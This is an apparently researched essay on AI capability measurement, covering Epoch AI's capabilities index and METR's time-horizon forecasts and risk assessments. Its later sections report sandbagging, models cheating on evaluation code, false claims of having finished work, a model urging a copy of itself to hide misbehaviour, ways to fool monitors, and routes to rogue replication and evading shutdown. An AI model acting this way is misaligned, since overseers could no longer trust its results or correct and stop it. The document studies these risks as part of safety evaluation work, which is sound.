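The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% credible interval for every other model. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the range are weak evidence of capability. Benchmarks vary widely in slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, are equally difficult on this scale, but a model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and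 only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's score may shift slightly even if nobody retests it. Unlike freezing the scores, refitting lets later evidence correct early mistakes, but a developer who bases a decision on the index should save a dated copy.

*The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high, GPT-6 Astra's 169. The frontier was at 122 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, according to Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that rate from o1-mini's score of 136.6 in September 2024 gives 167 for November 2026, and starting from o1 or o3 gives 169. Fable 5.2 is five to seven points above the trend, or roughly four to six months early. That is too little to establish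 an acceleration, because the scores of earlier frontier models are uncertain by one to four points in either direction.

Anthropic tracked the pace of progress with its own version of the index as part of the evaluations that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch AI*, another page of the notes, describes a dataset of about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

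A general index can also miss a dangerous ability in a single field. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low overall, and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model needs informative scores on only two benchmarks to be included in one of these, so a single odd result can change its score a lot.

### Anchors without a fixed harness

The index compares models on shared benchmarks but without a common harness. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself in a consistent set-up and takes the rest from leaderboards and developers' reports, which generally use different harnesses for different models. If a model has several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues use the highest. They exclude results from harnesses built for a single benchmark, which removes some of the most heavily tuned scores.

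How much a harness change shifts the index depends on the benchmark's slope. When Epoch AI changed the harness on SWE-bench Verified, one model's score moved by 15 percentage points. A change from 50% to 65% corresponds to 3 index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 8 on one as shallow as WeirdML. At 14 index points a year, that is about two and a half to six and a half months of progress. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect if the harnesses differ at random, but not if newer models generally run in better harnesses.

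A poor harness can also distort the scale, so that a mistake in testing one model changes the apparent progress between two others. In the example with three models, suppose the middle model scored only 12% on the hard benchmark because of a weak harness. The benchmarks would then appear to be 4 units apart, and growth from the old model to the new one would appear to be 5 units when it was really 4.

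The index therefore mixes progress in models with better harnesses and greater effort by testers. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates vary with how people evaluate the models, and suggests building infrastructure to produce comparable scores.

### Looking for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues proposed the index partly to give early warning of rapid acceleration, which might happen if, for example, AI systems automated AI research. Their detector fits two straight lines to the frontier scores, chooses the date where they meet, and raises an alarm if the second line is steeper than the first by a set factor.

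The detector was tested on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. In one simulation, 600 models appeared over ten years, each with scores on about a quarter of 30 benchmarks. With moderate noise, the detector found the change within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

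The detector also raised many false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the chance of a real doubling were 10% and the detector never missed one, an alarm would raise that chance to only 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector to prompt further investigation.

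The simulated conditions were also easier than real ones. A single number determined each simulated model's capability, benchmark difficulty rose at a constant rate, and no developer switched to a better harness partway through.

On real data, the detector found a break in April 2024. On the original scale, the frontier rose 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the twofold threshold, so the alarm would not have sounded. In a later analysis with data back to late 2021, Epoch AI estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Epoch AI also found a similar break in METR's time horizons, which grew 40% faster from October 2024.

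The most likely cause is reasoning models, although the first one came out five months after the estimated break in the index. This matters for Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" because the index showed a near-doubling in 2024 that probably had little to do with automated research.

### Writing new tasks at a model's limit

Both methods need harder tests before the old ones become too easy for models. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use an algorithm to generate harder tests. They test four abilities, including following instructions with constraints such as a fixed length or a required format.

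First, nine reference models try each candidate task 40 times. The program keeps the tasks that at least one of them passes between 20% and 80% of the time, estimates their difficulties and keeps those estimates fixed. A new model takes this anchor set. If it is beyond the range of the anchors, a search algorithm combines 823 basic requests with 83 kinds of constraint until it finds tasks that the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models also try these tasks, which places the new tasks on the existing scale.

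The algorithm aims for a 50% pass rate because tasks at that level are the most informative. In an item response model, the information from one attempt is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of passing. This is 0.25 at a 50% pass rate and about 0.05 at 95%, so one task that the AI system passes half the time is as informative as about five that it nearly always passes. Freshly generated tasks also cannot have been in the system's training data, though the anchors may have been.

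The scale can extend only a limited distance beyond the reference models. If a new model is 3 units above the strongest of them, that reference model passes a task at the new model's limit 5% of the time, or about twice in 40 attempts. If the gap is 5 units, the reference model passes 0.7% of the time and has a 76% chance of failing all 40 attempts. When it fails them all, evaluators can tell that the task is hard but not how hard. They would have to add stronger models to the reference group before the gap became too wide.

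Cost would be another obstacle with long agent tasks. At AISI's average of $10 for a run with a large token budget, 40 attempts by each of nine models would cost $3,600 per task. Adding constraints to a writing request is also much easier than inventing a realistic cyberattack slightly harder than the last one.

### Whether the units are equal

Claims about acceleration assume that a unit represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI makes this assumption explicit, suggesting that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, so the 2024 acceleration may be an artefact.

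Whether progress in time horizons appears to accelerate can depend on the unit. If four successive models reach 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the increases are 1, 2 and 4 hours, which looks like acceleration. Measured in doublings, each increase is the same. The models rank in the same order either way, and their results cannot show which unit measures capability itself.

The index's units come from the assumed S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% is worth twice as much as a rise from 27% to 50%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data equally well. With that line, the first rise is worth only 1.65 times as much as the second. Lewis considers this a minor problem because a different curve would leave the overall picture much the same.

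The more serious objection is that the mix of benchmarks changed. From 2024, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models do best. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The index may therefore have begun to measure something slightly different just as reasoning models arrived, which would make them look like a bigger advance in general capability than they were.

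METR's suite may similarly join very short tasks to longer ones that separate models more sharply. If so, the two series do not confirm each other, because agreement between them would reduce the risk of a false alarm only if their errors were independent.

Steeper benchmarks alone should not make the index accelerate, because the program estimates each benchmark's slope. Lewis's argument works only if the S-curve fits old and new benchmarks differently, or if the mix of skills has changed. Lewis accepts that the slopes are also consistent with a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

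Comparing groups of models can separate some of these explanations. If the scale is stretched above a certain score, every group should seem to speed up on passing that score, whatever the date. If a new training method sped up progress, only models that use it should speed up, even when others reach the same scores. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This is evidence against simple stretching, provided the two groups' scores overlap. The objection about the mix of skills remains, because tests that favour reasoning models would produce the same pattern.

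To test that complaint, evaluators need series with a constant mix. Epoch AI checked the index against other measures, including METR's horizons and an index made only of mathematics tests. Both accelerated in 2024, but the WeirdML benchmark did not. Lewis takes this as a sign that the acceleration depends on the choice of tests, though noise can also hide a real change in a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues got similar growth rates from 100 random selections of benchmarks, but a random selection keeps roughly the same mix. The evidence is too weak to show how much of the near-doubling was real.

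### What the order of models can support

Some conclusions depend only on the order in which a scale ranks models. An evaluator can use that order to tell whether a new model has passed a fixed reference point, such as an earlier model or a set of tasks that experts consider dangerous. The order is also enough to measure time lags. If an open-weight model matches a commercial one released four months earlier, the lag is four months on any scale that keeps the same order.

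A trend that has been straight for several years is still useful for limited forecasts, even if its units have no deeper meaning, and results from later models can show those forecasts to be wrong. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's results.

A threshold based on the rate of progress is harder to defend, because a ranking alone cannot show that one year brought twice as much progress as another. Lewis accepts that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger when their sizes are very different, so an enormous acceleration might still be obvious, but a doubling might not.

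Anthropic's policy partly avoids this difficulty by giving its example in effective computing power, which measures how much more computing an older training method would need to match a new model. Matching requires only ranking the models by capability, and computing power has a real unit. But the estimates are very imprecise. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability, with rates from the three model families they used ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold.

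Even the order of models is unreliable when their scores are close. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored models on five question-and-answer benchmarks, using only the half of the questions that least favoured particular model families. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order. But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other changed order, compared with 11% to 25% when the researchers dropped questions at random. On the fifth, about a third of these close pairs changed order either way. A new model that beats the record by a point may therefore be ahead because of the choice of questions.

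## A trend used as a warning: METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR used its time-horizon trend to judge whether OpenAI's models would soon become dangerous. OpenAI had given it early access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. METR concluded that neither this model nor its successors over the next six months were likely to make an AI takeover possible if progress stayed on trend. That forecast can now be checked against later models.

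METR's report considers two developments that could lead to a takeover. In the first, AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or cause a rapid surge in AI capability in some other way. In the second, "rogue replication", AI systems acquire the money and computers they need to run independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down. Either could happen inside a company before it released the model responsible, so METR needed to look ahead.

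### From the trend to a judgement of low risk

METR's argument had five steps:

1. It measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. This fell between the predictions of the long-run trend, which doubles about every seven months, and a faster recent trend that doubles every four. METR therefore treated the model as on trend.
2. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a horizon for this model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years.
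3. In each sample, it projected that growth forward from a date 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
4. For each future date, it took the horizon that only 2.5% of samples exceeded. For April 2026, this worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would stay below 20 hours, and adopted 20 hours as its upper bound.
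5. It argued that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak to cause either development.

The worst case left a fair amount of room for error. If "April" means the end of the month, the horizon had 222 days to grow, including the 60-day head start. To grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to 13 hours 25 minutes in that time, it would have to double every 96 days, faster than the 109 days that METR's data then showed for models since 2024. If it started at 350 minutes, the top of the confidence interval, doubling every 185 days would be enough.

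METR said that a time horizon of 20 hours would not be dangerous, but did not say what time horizon would be. The trend could therefore suggest when models might pass 20 hours, but not how far above 20 hours a dangerous time horizon would be.

The fifth step relies on the argument that researchers must check a model's code unless the model is very reliable. If reviewing and correcting the code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, researchers who check everything cannot become ten times as fast. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. Rogue replication would require even more reliability, because the model would have to evade law enforcement and fraud investigators.

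METR also argued that models do worse in practice than on its tests. Some models that solved hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In a randomised trial in METR's progress report for mid-2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they thought the tools had made them faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about models a year later, but the argument about checking does not depend on the trial.

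### How the projection compares with the models of 2026

METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models, and it held for them. If horizons had doubled every 165 days, the rate in METR's original series for models since 2023, OpenAI would have reached about five hours by mid-April. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, published on April 10, was 5.7 hours under its usual rules and 13 hours with cheating counted as success. Even the higher figure is just below the worst case.

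Anthropic's models progressed faster. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as METR's report, had a horizon of nearly five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, in early February, with about 12 hours. METR's worst case for the end of April was higher, at 13 hours 25 minutes, but a straight line on a log scale from 350 minutes at the start of the projection to that figure passes through about 10 hours in early February. If the OpenAI projection had been applied to the whole industry, a model would have exceeded its worst case within three months.

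This is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the interval describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that is wider above 12 hours than below, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true horizon was above 10 hours, a 45% chance that it was above April's worst case, and a 28% chance that it was above 20 hours.

It is equally unclear whether Opus 4.6 broke the trend. Going from five hours to 12 in two and a half months means doubling about every 60 days, more than twice as fast as METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. But without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was only 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed near five hours without those tasks, the doubling time was about 145 days, close to the trend.

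Claude Mythos Preview is even harder to compare with the projection. METR published an estimate for an early version on May 8, 2026, within the six months the forecast covered. On the same day, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The tasks therefore could not show whether Mythos Preview had passed METR's 20-hour bound.

The new tasks and software that METR introduced in January 2026 probably do not explain the jump to 12 hours, because the March correction roughly cancelled out their effect on recent models.

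### Whether the judgement of low risk was right

METR's conclusion could hold even if its forecast was wrong. The conclusion holds if horizons stay below 20 hours or if a 20-hour horizon is too short for either danger, and the second claim has better support.

In February and March 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Rogue replication outside a company is a different problem, but it also requires evading shutdown. The November judgement was therefore probably right, but with less margin than it implied.

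There is also little sign that research has sped up tenfold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers could be working much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places none of the three GPT-5.6 models at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both assessments came after METR's six months had ended, when models were more capable.

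### Cotra's forecast and the choice of slope

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used the same trend to forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because progress might have sped up recently.

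On March 5, seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. One reason was the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, so Cotra did not treat them as typical of METR's tasks.

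Most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the assumed doubling time. Faster rates were already visible in 2025, when ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from five hours in late November 2025 and allowing 400 days of growth, the published rates give:

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
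|---|---|---|
| 212 days | Kwa and colleagues, models of 2019–2025 | 18 hours |
| 185 days | ryan_greenblatt, progress in 2024 | 22 hours |
| 135 days | ryan_greenblatt, progress in 2025 | 39 hours |
| 89 days | METR's new version, models since 2024 | 113 hours |

Cotra's January figure implies a doubling every 177 days, and the March figure implies one every 93 days or less. METR published the 89-day rate two weeks after the January forecast.

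Using the fastest available rate would sometimes have been unwise. According to ryan_greenblatt, there were reasonably strong arguments in early 2025 for expecting very fast progress, which might have meant horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

By November 2026, the January forecast looked too low and the March one possibly too high. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) covers the update by Kinniment and colleagues and cites a news report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a horizon of about 40 hours, it is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and less than half of the March figure. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer tasks.

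Faisal also reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), so the trend remained exponential. Cotra's January extrapolation failed because it assumed too slow a rate, while METR's extrapolation for OpenAI held. The measurements for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were too imprecise to distinguish a sudden jump from ordinary progress.

The faster rate may not apply to every dangerous ability. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. According to Faisal, models still did worse than people at work that requires judgement. This fits METR's view that its tests overstate practical ability, though the gap could close.

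### What METR checked besides the trend

A model can land on the trend line even if something has gone wrong with its test. METR therefore looked for ways in which it might have seriously underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Count cheating as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
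| Both | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs. Some were ambiguous, and others relied on tools the model did not have. Removing them raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the faults had lowered both models' scores without changing the measured growth between them. Because METR looked for faults only in failed runs, the check was very unlikely to lower the estimate.

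To find cheating, METR had GPT-5 review 385 runs. It flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Those 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, changed the horizon by about an hour.

With both changes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR described this as still far from concerning. That is reasonable for the model itself, but the 20-hour bound has to hold for six months of growth. With a doubling every 185 days, a time horizon of 17.4 hours in November would pass 20 hours within six weeks. The bound therefore depends on treating the cheating runs as failures, which METR had good reason to do because it considered all 14 to be unambiguous cheating.

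METR also used two tasks that it estimated would take a person more than 20 hours. One was to write a program that recommends when and where to stargaze, and the other was to build a text adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. Two tasks are a very small sample, but they tested the model at the length that mattered without relying on a fitted curve.

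Some questions only OpenAI could answer. METR had introduced a checklist of such questions when it tested GPT-5, and used it again. OpenAI gave assurances that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- METR's results fitted what OpenAI expected from the computing power used in training;
- it had shared any technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve performance;
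- the model did not perform critical safety work inside the company or control security there without human oversight.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a favourable report, and it could also have made an honest mistake. But information from a developer can reveal problems that are not visible in a trend. On November 12, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally repeat its runs. METR did so, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Without the warning, a bug that lowered the score by a quarter could have gone unnoticed, because the result would still have looked roughly on trend.

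### Looking for deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its ability. METR thought a model like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise METR's tasks as a test, so METR could not assume the model was trying its best.

METR examined 81 transcripts in which the model's written reasoning was visible. Only 31 came from RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that tests ability. The others came from scenarios designed to test whether a model would behave harmfully or undermine its overseers. An automated monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms.

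In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. If it catches real ones at the same rate, finding none in 31 runs makes it unlikely that the model reasoned openly about sandbagging in more than about 12% of such runs. A lower rate could easily have gone unnoticed, and METR called its evidence weak.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, was less reassured. Its results appear in the model's system card, which is OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. Apollo found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max deceived about as often as GPT-5 overall, but in some tasks it showed higher rates of strategic sandbagging and of falsely claiming to have finished. These results made it worth checking whether the model held back on METR's tasks, though they don't show that it did.

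An unexpected dip below the trend could be a sign of sandbagging, but only a large dip would stand out. METR published a horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and one of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 105 days later. Growth from GPT-5 at the long-run rate would have given 193 minutes, so the newer model was 16% below that projection. It was about 35% below a projection that assumes a doubling every four months. METR reasonably saw nothing suspicious, because the result was close to the trend through all the models. But a model that could manage 324 minutes and hid half its ability would have produced the same score, and 324 minutes is inside METR's confidence interval.

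Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than these intervals imply, since much of the error is common to both. But some sandbagging would not cause a dip in the trend. If every model's measured horizon were half its true horizon, the slope would stay the same, and if the hidden share grew slightly with each model, progress would seem to slow gradually. A model with access to the published trend could also sandbag just enough to match it.

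Sandbagging is only one possible cause of a drop in scores. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of 41 hacking challenges, while GPT-5 had solved 29. But in OpenAI's own tests, the new model passed four simulated attacks that GPT-5 had failed. The most likely explanation for the difference is compaction, the feature that condenses the record of a long run. OpenAI let the model use it fully, whereas Irregular had little time to experiment with it, so a poor harness probably caused the drop.

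A dip is more informative if other evidence predicts a higher score. METR compared its result with other benchmarks and with OpenAI's expectations based on training compute. A model that sandbagged only on tests of dangerous abilities would score below trend on those tests and stay on trend elsewhere. Evaluators could then test it in a different harness and read its reasoning on the tasks it had unexpectedly failed. If it scored low everywhere, they would have to rely on the developer's prediction.

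### How much a model's reasoning reveals

Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the model writes down what affects its behaviour. In 2025, METR gave models clues to questions the models could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had used the clue. More complex reasoning was easier to detect. A carefully planned attempt to match a trend might therefore show up in a model's reasoning, but a decision to give up early on a hard task takes very little thought and might not.

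In early 2026, METR found that the companies' most capable models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. It based this on information about the models' design, the companies' statements that they had not trained the reasoning to look legible, and the models' results on four benchmarks without written reasoning. The finding applies only to the models of that time, so evaluators have to repeat the tests as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

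Monitors also have weaknesses. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. This would be much harder for current models, because they plan in reasoning that monitors can read. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

By June 2026, the evidence had become more mixed. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reason extensively about being tested. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems, but said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

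### Further training and unreleased models

A stable series measures each model as the developer supplies it. If the developer or a thief trains the model further, the gain appears in the series only when someone tests the new version. METR asked OpenAI about known techniques, but OpenAI could not report an improvement that nobody had yet discovered. METR has also studied whether models have a latent ability to control what appears in their reasoning. Ordinary tests could miss such an ability until further training brought it out.

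METR's forecasts were meant to cover further training by the developer. For GPT-5, METR had judged the risk from "incremental" development, defined as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. This was partly circular, because the definition excluded the large gains that would cause concern. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report replaced that definition with six months of development without an exceptional breakthrough or increase in computing power. METR said it would define the period covered by inputs such as time and computing power from then on, because evaluators can observe these without first knowing how capable the next model is.

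The series also lags behind the models that companies use internally, because METR adds a model only after its public release. METR's projection assumed that internal models had a 60-day head start. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a 60-day lead makes the best internal horizon 1.4 times the public one, and a 120-day lead makes it 1.9 times. METR chose 60 days before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. Confidential information later made METR more confident in the 20-hour bound, but readers cannot check that part of the reasoning.

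Evaluators don't have to guess about internal models if they can test them directly. For its early 2026 assessment, METR got access to internal models at four companies and information about how the companies used them. It considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than tests of each model at release. Such assessments could detect a dangerous model months before it appeared on the public chart, if companies continued to give METR access.

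## When the anchor tasks become too easy

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. By the spring of 2026 the best models failed very few, so METR attached its warning about horizons above 16 hours when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May. The suite had grown in January, but no task in it takes people more than 30 hours.

A month later, METR (2026) could not set any upper bound on the ability of Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to bound the model by testing alone. It described the results as consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported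 that reading. But without an upper bound, the results are also consistent with an advance well above the trend.

By September, METR was relying on even fewer tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that a program can check. The main evidence was one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. This evidence shows which model is stronger but not how many doublings separate them, so nobody could add the result to a trend line. METR made these observations on September 23 but did not publish them until November 9, after Anthropic had reviewed and edited the text.

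### Why solved tasks carry little information

The information in one attempt is proportional to P(1 − P), so it shrinks towards zero as success becomes certain. The table shows this for tasks that take people eight hours, using the same slope of 0.7 per doubling as earlier for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's suite has 31 tasks that take at least that long.

| Model's 50% horizon | Chance on an 8-hour task | P(1 − P) | Expected successes on 31 such tasks |
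|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.250 | 15.5 |
| 16 hours | 67% | 0.222 | 20.7 |
| 64 hours | 89% | 0.097 | 27.6 |
| 256 hours | 97% | 0.028 | 30.1 |

Doubling the horizon from 8 to 16 hours adds about five successes, but quadrupling it from 64 to 256 hours adds between two and three. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reported in November 2026, that quadrupling takes more than seven months. Two or three faulty tasks could hide it. The real suite does slightly better than the table because some of its long tasks take more than eight hours.

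Very short tasks add almost no information about a model with a long horizon. If the horizon is 12 hours, 66 tasks of 30 seconds together provide less than a fifth as much information as one 12-hour task. Repeating the long tasks is of limited help, because a model tends to solve a given task every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be unanimous if runs were independent, but 83% are. When a model is near the ceiling of the task set, evaluators therefore need new tasks more than extra runs.

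The uncertainty also becomes lopsided. Failures on long tasks stop the estimate from rising. If a model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so no estimate fits best. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and its 95% interval runs from that estimate divided by 2.3 to that estimate multiplied by 5.5.

When an ordinary benchmark becomes too easy, its scores level off near the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, compares METR's suite with the multiple-choice test MMLU. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024, and they can't legitimately score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The plateau makes it obvious that the test can no longer measure progress. METR's scale has no maximum, so its estimates keep rising after they have stopped being reliable. METR's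 Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Opus 4.6's horizon, which Becker remembered as 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at the November rate.

Weaker models are still easy to measure at this point. The ceiling affects only the strongest model, the one whose distance from a threshold the developer needs to know. Evaluators write most of their tasks for the models they have, and the longest tasks cost the most to write and to time. A suite therefore tends to run out of hard tasks just as models reach abilities that nobody has had to test before.

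### Longer tasks without enough human timings

METR responded with an update by Kinniment and colleagues, published on November 20, 2026, which covers public models and abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

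Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, as Lee points out. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would take 9,600 hours and cost at least $480,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part. Some of the money would also go to failed attempts, which METR doesn't count when it estimates a task's length.

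The alternative is to ask an expert to estimate how long a task would take. If the errors are as large as those METR found in such estimates, an evaluator needs nearly two independent estimates to match the precision of one timing.

If estimates of task length are noisy, the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be overestimates, and averaging cannot remove this bias. A strong model that solves those tasks gets credit for more work than it did. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%.

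METR also tried SIMEX, a technique that adds extra random errors to the task lengths, measures how much these raise the horizons, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no errors. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough because it extrapolates into a range with no data. When METR used a single slope for all models, the same correction changed the horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. A shared slope therefore seems to make the estimate much less sensitive to these errors.

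The errors hardly affected the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so they mainly raise the most recent estimates in the trend. The horizon grew about 200-fold, or 7.6 doublings, from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. Correcting only the last point removes 0.6 of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time by about 9%. The effect would be larger over the shorter, more recent periods that forecasters tend to prefer.

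Measuring task length in human time makes it easy to add tasks to a suite, because each new task is already on the old scale and needs no anchors. But errors in the length estimates distort the results. If the estimates for all the new tasks are double the true lengths, models' measured horizons gain an extra doubling as they progress from the old tasks to the new ones, and the chart shows 3.6 months of progress that never happened. To check for this, evaluators can run several models on both sets and estimate each task's difficulty from the results. If new tasks labelled 16 hours are about as hard for models as old tasks labelled 8 hours, the new labels are probably too long, although the new tasks might also be easier for models in some other way. This comparison requires old and new tasks of overlapping length, so evaluators can't make it if they add only very long tasks.

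### Tasks that need judgement

The tasks that METR can score with a program leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which question to study. METR therefore had models design new AI evaluations, and its researchers graded them. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

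The models are improving at this work too. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach the grade METR calls "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can be competent without being worth a researcher's time. But a rise of a grade or two in a year is not enough to predict when models will cross a threshold, because nobody knows whether the next grade takes as much progress as the last. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

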